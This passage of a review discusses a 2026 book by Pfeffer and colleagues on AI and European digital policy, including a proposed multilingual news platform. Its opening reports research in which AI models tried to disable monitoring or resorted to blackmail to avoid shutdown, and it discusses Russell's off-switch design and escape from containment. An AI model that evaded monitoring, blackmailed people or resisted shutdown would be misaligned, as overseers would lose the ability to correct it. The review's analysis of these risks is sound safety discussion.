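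The authors call such behaviour "logically almost inevitable", but the results varied too much to support that. OpenAI reported that its model o1 tried to disable the monitoring in about 5 percent of runs, while Anthropic reported blackmail in 84 percent of runs in one version of its scenario. In both cases researchers had set up the conflict on purpose, so the figures do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The cause is also uncertain. The authors point out that models are trained on the internet's many stories about machines that resist being switched off. Better training data might help if the models are mainly imitating these stories, but if the fixed goal is the cause, developers need a different design.

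Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour, which gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it acts without asking, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it lets a person decide, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person will stop the action whenever it would do harm. The advantage shrinks if the person often judges badly, and it disappears if the machine is already certain that the action is good.

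Pfeffer and his co-authors object that someone would have to program human values precisely, and that the machine would have to recognise every conflict with them. Russell's design is meant to avoid the need to specify values precisely. The second objection is more serious, because a machine that is confident but wrong would not ask for guidance.

### Is talk of extinction a diversion?

The authors dismiss as a diversion most talk of a superintelligence that becomes conscious, develops a will of its own and decides to wipe out humanity. They write that humaneness is under greater threat at present than humankind. Yet they do not rule out AGI, and they admit that the technical control problem is unsolved. They also warn against ignoring the possibility of a loss of control just because "doomsayers" talk about it.

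These positions do not strictly contradict one another, because a danger can be real and a company can still use it for publicity. But you can't judge how large a danger is from a speaker's motive. The authors have also picked the weakest version of the warning. As they explain clearly in chapter 4, a system does not need consciousness to prevent its own shutdown.

The same reply applies to another German-speaking critic, Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), she said that people who warn about AI, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, rely on a partly refuted theory that the brain works like a neural network. Even if she is right about that, a machine could be dangerous without resembling a brain.

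The charge of diversion fits Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have AI companies to promote, better than it fits Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Hinton puts the chance of the worst case at 10 to 20 percent, and the authors accuse him and other experts of an astonishing willingness to take risks. They ask whether an engineer would fly in an aeroplane that was likely to crash, which is a good comparison but supports Hinton's warning.

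The concern also predates OpenAI. A month before the company was founded, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that people should take the gravest risks very seriously even if they are improbable. They wrote the discussion paper for a foundation of the effective altruism movement.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether such warnings distract people from present harms. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Lawmakers with limited time may react differently, so the argument that such warnings distract could still be right about politics.

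In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he has no patience with people who still dismiss the danger by naming a new threshold. Skill in mathematics does not show that a system will escape control. But Pfeffer and his co-authors thought AI superior to humans was a long way off partly because they expected language models to stagnate, and the models have kept improving.

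They are right that the control problem is political, since somebody has to be able to make a company stop. But it is also technical, because a parliament's order to shut down a dangerous system is only useful if the company is still able to shut it down.

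## What does Pfeffer propose, and what is he doing now?

Pfeffer wants Europe to build its own digital services as well as regulate American ones. His main project is a publicly funded platform that would offer television news from every EU country in all 24 official languages. In the 2026 book, he and his co-authors also call for stricter rules on large companies and for changes at universities and in the media.

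### From the broadcasters to his own organisation

By his own account for Medientage, Pfeffer advised the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) from 2022 to early 2023. He worked on "A European Perspective", a project in which public broadcasters share and translate one another's news. The EBU's *Providing a European Perspective* (2021) gives the example of a visitor to the French site francetvinfo.fr who could stay on the site and read, in French, a story that the Finnish broadcaster YLE had just published.

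In the EBU's *From Covid-19 to Europe at war* (2023), the organisation's president, Delphine Ernotte-Cunci, counted 365 million "impressions" for 20,000 stories, or about 18,000 per story. However, an impression only means that a story appeared on someone's screen.

The Council for European Public Space followed in 2023. The European Cultural Foundation's *Council for European Public Space* describes the members as eminent Europeans but does not name them. The Council wants the EU to invest heavily in a democratic digital public space. It is lobbying on the EU's long-term budget and on AgoraEU, a programme for culture, media and civil society that the European Commission proposed in 2025. The foundation reports no funding for the platform.

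On 25 March 2025 the Council for European Public Space published an appeal to the parties negotiating Germany's next coalition. It asked them to secure digital sovereignty, the ability of people, institutions and states to decide about their own data and digital tools. A year later, Pfeffer and colleagues wrote that the German government and the Commission had begun to address the need for independent digital infrastructure, but they did not credit the appeal.

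The Council also contributed to a policy paper that the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation published in December 2024. *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (Bria, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) explains how the EU could depend less on foreign technology companies. The economist Francesca Bria proposes a "EuroStack", a European supply of chips, cloud services, data and AI. Johnny Ryan wants the Commission to enforce the laws it already has, and Sophie Bloemen wants public bodies to support digital tools that communities govern themselves. Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch would attach conditions to public money for AI, and Annarosa Pesole would protect workers from software that manages them. Leevi Saari writes about competition in AI, and Pfeffer writes about news.

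FEPS also published the 2026 book, and the European Parliament helped pay for both publications, though neither represents its views. In the book, the authors recommend a platform and disclose that Pfeffer's organisation developed it.

Pfeffer also makes his case as a journalist. His article "Demokratie statt Algokratie" ("Democracy Instead of Algocracy") appeared in the magazine *Neue Gesellschaft/Frankfurter Hefte* in January 2024. Algocracy is rule by algorithms, in which automated systems take over decisions that citizens and their representatives should make. In "Whatever it takes", a 2025 opinion piece for the German site netzpolitik.org, he argued that fact-checking is not enough and that Europe must also strengthen the professionals who report true stories. In April 2026 he spoke in Barcelona at the launch of his and his colleagues' book, on a panel about a minimum age for digital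 services.

### How the news platform would work

In *DELPHI Media Platform*, Pfeffer (2025) describes the platform as a search engine for broadcasters' existing video libraries. A station puts a news report online as usual and releases it for the platform, but the report stays on the station's own server. When a viewer in Lisbon searches for news about rents, the platform also searches Finnish and Polish reports and plays the one she chooses with Portuguese subtitles or an automatic voice-over. The 2026 book calls the project See.EU.

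Public broadcasters would come first, followed by private stations, non-profit media and cultural institutions. Viewers could set up their own interest profiles, and anyone could inspect the program that recommends reports. It would have to offer a variety of views and could not use personal data commercially.

Broadcasters often buy the rights to pictures and music for one country only. A 2019 EU directive lets them clear the rights for online news in their home country and then show it across the EU, so Pfeffer thinks this legal obstacle has gone and they need no additional rights. That is a little too optimistic, because the directive covers online services under a broadcaster's control and responsibility. A joint platform run by someone else might not qualify, even if the videos stay on the stations' servers.

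The translation technology exists. Pfeffer and his colleagues accept that it makes mistakes and would not use it for literature or political negotiations, but they consider it good enough for news. It probably is most of the time, though a missing "not" in a report about a minister could do real damage. The platform would therefore need a quick way to correct subtitles and a clear rule about who is liable for them.

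Several smaller services already do part of what Pfeffer proposes. The EBU's *YEP News* (2025) presents a public site with selected stories in five languages, drawn from a shared newsroom that collects nearly 3,000 stories a day. DW's *ChatEurope* introduces a chatbot from 15 partners that answers questions about European news in all EU languages. The European Cultural Foundation describes Display Europe, a cooperative in which 60 outlets actively share their work. Pfeffer wants viewers to have all the television news from all member states, and none of these services offers that.

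His idea has reached the European Parliament, whose technology assessment panel found the platform technically feasible in a study published in 2023. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *European News Streaming Platform*, six academics then spent more than ten months studying the legal and economic side and presented their report in Strasbourg. Neither study commits the EU to building the platform.

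### Who would pay, decide and watch?

Pfeffer roughly estimates the cost at no more than 40 million euros a year. That would be about nine cents for each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, or 0.15 percent of the 27 billion euros that Europe's public broadcasters receive. The EU would pay, because he does not expect a commercial service to put democracy first.

In his chapter for Bria and colleagues, Pfeffer proposes to protect the publicly funded platform's independence by giving it a non-profit operator and forbidding governments and EU institutions to decide what it shows. Stations would need a licence in a member state and would have to contribute all their news and political documentaries or none, so that they could not show foreigners a more flattering selection. Broadcasters, parliaments, the Commission, the Council of the EU, civil society, academics and media regulators would all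 help appoint the body supervising the management.

Pfeffer has not settled how far the EU should be involved. In the DELPHI paper, he promises governance without EU institutions, but a few pages later he wants the platform built by an independent body accountable to the Parliament and the Commission. Whoever appoints the supervisors or renews the budget can put pressure on a platform without changing its reports. Pfeffer replies that public broadcasting has combined public money with independence for over 70 years. This has worked in many countries, but some governments have taken control of their broadcasters. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the platform would then translate those governments' propaganda into 23 more languages and present it beside real journalism.

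The claim that the platform makes no editorial choices is also too simple, because someone has to decide which of several hundred reports about an election appears at the top. Pfeffer and colleagues themselves write that algorithms gain power over society by showing some content and suppressing the rest. Open code would let outsiders see how the platform uses that power, but the platform would still have it.

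Finding an audience may be harder than finding the money. *A multilingual news platform for better informed EU citizens* (2025), the European Science-Media Hub's interview with two researchers from the second study, reports that only about one in ten stories in traditional media concerns the EU and that about 30 percent of citizens had recently found no EU news. These figures show a gap in supply, but people who find little European news may not be looking for it. "A European Perspective" placed translated stories on sites that people already visited, whereas a new platform would have to attract visitors.

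Pfeffer therefore wants a "findability obligation" that would require services such as TikTok, X and Instagram to display independently selected professional news. This could work, but the project would then rely on the companies it is meant to make Europe less dependent on. He also wants the platforms to pay a levy for journalism, and mentions Canada and Australia as models with side effects to avoid. One serious side effect came in 2023, when Meta responded to Canada's law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there.

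### Smart regulation

The 2026 book proposes "smart regulation" that would be strict with dominant companies and leave more room for small and medium-sized ones. Lawmakers would set a public goal, such as protecting fundamental rights, and let engineers find the technical solution. Competition authorities could intervene before a company became dominant, without having to prove that it had abused its position. Companies would also have to make their products work with their rivals' products.

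Nvidia shows why this last rule matters. It dominates the market for chips used to train AI, and its software CUDA works properly only with its own chips. Customers who have written programs with CUDA would have to rewrite them to switch manufacturers, so they usually buy from Nvidia again. Requiring such software to work on other chips would help competitors without dictating how chips are designed.

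Pfeffer and his colleagues also want independent experts to test AI before it reaches the market, as new cars are tested. They complain that under the EU's AI Act of 2024 all manufacturers certify their own products, but the act requires outside assessment in some cases, such as many medical devices that use AI. Extending this to all AI would be expensive, and a fixed fee that Microsoft would hardly notice could ruin a start-up. Pfeffer and his colleagues want to favour smaller companies, so they would have to exempt low-risk products or use public money for the tests.

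The case for testing in advance rests on the precautionary principle, the legal principle of acting before anyone can prove damage, as Nemitz recommends. Pfeffer and colleagues contrast this with the American practice of suing companies afterwards, in which judges often have to apply very old laws. Europe can do both. Under a revised EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defective software, including AI.

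Pfeffer and his colleagues see no reliable evidence that such regulation slows European innovation. They point to environmental laws, which gave companies a reason to develop cleaner technology and created a market for it. That is a good example of regulation helping innovation, but other rules have had drawbacks. In 2022 the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The privacy benefits may justify these losses, but Pfeffer and his colleagues should have discussed such findings.

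Their critics do not all want to abolish the rules. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, asks the EU to balance consumer protection with the competitiveness of its technology sector. CEPS's *Building One Europe One Market* (2026) recommends making digital laws easier to comply with, so that they unite the European market instead of fragmenting it. Pfeffer and colleagues also complain that too many separate laws and authorities raise costs for businesses.

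CEPS and Pfeffer and colleagues disagree more about company size. CEPS wants European digital companies to grow until they can compete worldwide, while Pfeffer and colleagues distrust "European champions" and prefer many medium-sized firms. Bria, by contrast, praises Airbus in the 2024 paper, which four countries built up together and which now has more than half of the world airliner market. Small firms can adapt AI models and build good products with them, but the most powerful models need enormous data centres. Pfeffer and colleagues themselves note that Elon Musk's Colossus will be larger than all the EU's planned "AI factories" combined. A Europe of medium-sized firms would probably have to share public computing centres or keep renting computing power from American companies.

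New laws will achieve little if nobody enforces the existing ones. Pfeffer and his co-authors want citizens and campaign groups to be able to take companies to court under every digital law, as they often can under the GDPR. They would also merge the authorities for competition, consumer protection, data protection and AI, following the American Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which once fined Facebook billions of dollars. A merged authority could use what it learned in one investigation in the next, but it would also be a single target for political interference. They mention that the Trump administration is restricting the FTC's independence, which is a good reason to keep more than one authority.

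Meanwhile, the EU has been moving in the opposite direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would loosen parts of the GDPR and postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Pfeffer and colleagues object that the Commission skipped its usual public consultation and impact assessment. They wrote their book while this was still a proposal, so it can't be relied on for the deadlines that now apply.

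### Deliberation, universities and the media

Pfeffer and his colleagues think democracy requires deliberation as well as voting, and they do not think a machine can deliberate for citizens. Before they vote, citizens have to exchange reasons, look at a problem from other people's point of view and be willing to change their minds.

They criticise the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and presented in 2024. Group members write down their opinions, the system drafts a joint statement, and the members criticise the draft so the system can improve it. Habermas objected in a letter to one of the authors that a machine has no perspective of its own and so cannot adopt anyone else's.

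This shows why a machine should not be a member of the group, but it does not rule out using one to help draft the statement, because the participants still read the statement and can reject it. The danger is that they approve a pleasant compromise without having understood one another. A good human chair could prevent that by making them explain their reasons first.

The authors want universities to prepare people, especially engineers, for such debates. Every student of science or technology would take at least one course on the social effects of their subject, and could choose to earn an additional certificate or a full master's degree. They also propose a new profession, "engineers for democracy", whose members alone could certify high-risk AI systems. They compare it to environmental engineering, which grew after the law required environmental assessments. The comparison is helpful,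 but nobody can test for damage to democracy the way a laboratory tests for mercury in a river, so the new profession would need agreed standards before it could certify anything.

The media need money and a direct connection to their readers. Pfeffer and colleagues want to end Google and Meta's dominance of online advertising and make platforms as responsible for what they distribute as newspapers are for what they publish. Full responsibility would give platforms a strong reason to remove fraudulent advertisements. It would also tempt them to delete lawful but controversial posts, because wrongly deleting a post costs a company far less than a lawsuit. Limiting this responsibility to paid advertisements would avoid most of the problem.

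### What individuals, institutions and states can do

The book ends with advice at three levels. An individual can use the messenger Signal instead of WhatsApp, a school can move its parents' groups off WhatsApp, and a state can stop buying software that ties it to one supplier.

One objection is that one person's choice of software changes very little. In a class of 25 families, a mother who switches to Signal alone can no longer reach the other 24, but nobody loses contact if all the parents switch together. The authors write that technology companies need their users more than the users need them, but this is true only of users who act together. The advice to schools, clubs and employers is therefore more useful than the list of apps for individuals. The authors also admit that education and personal effort will succeed only alongside far-reaching laws.

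Governments can change much more with one decision. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is moving its administration, with 60,000 civil servants, from Microsoft to open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and adapt. Munich had made the same switch earlier but went back to Microsoft. In early 2026 the city changed course again and adopted a score that measures how much its computer systems depend on particular suppliers. One of the book's authors helped develop the score.
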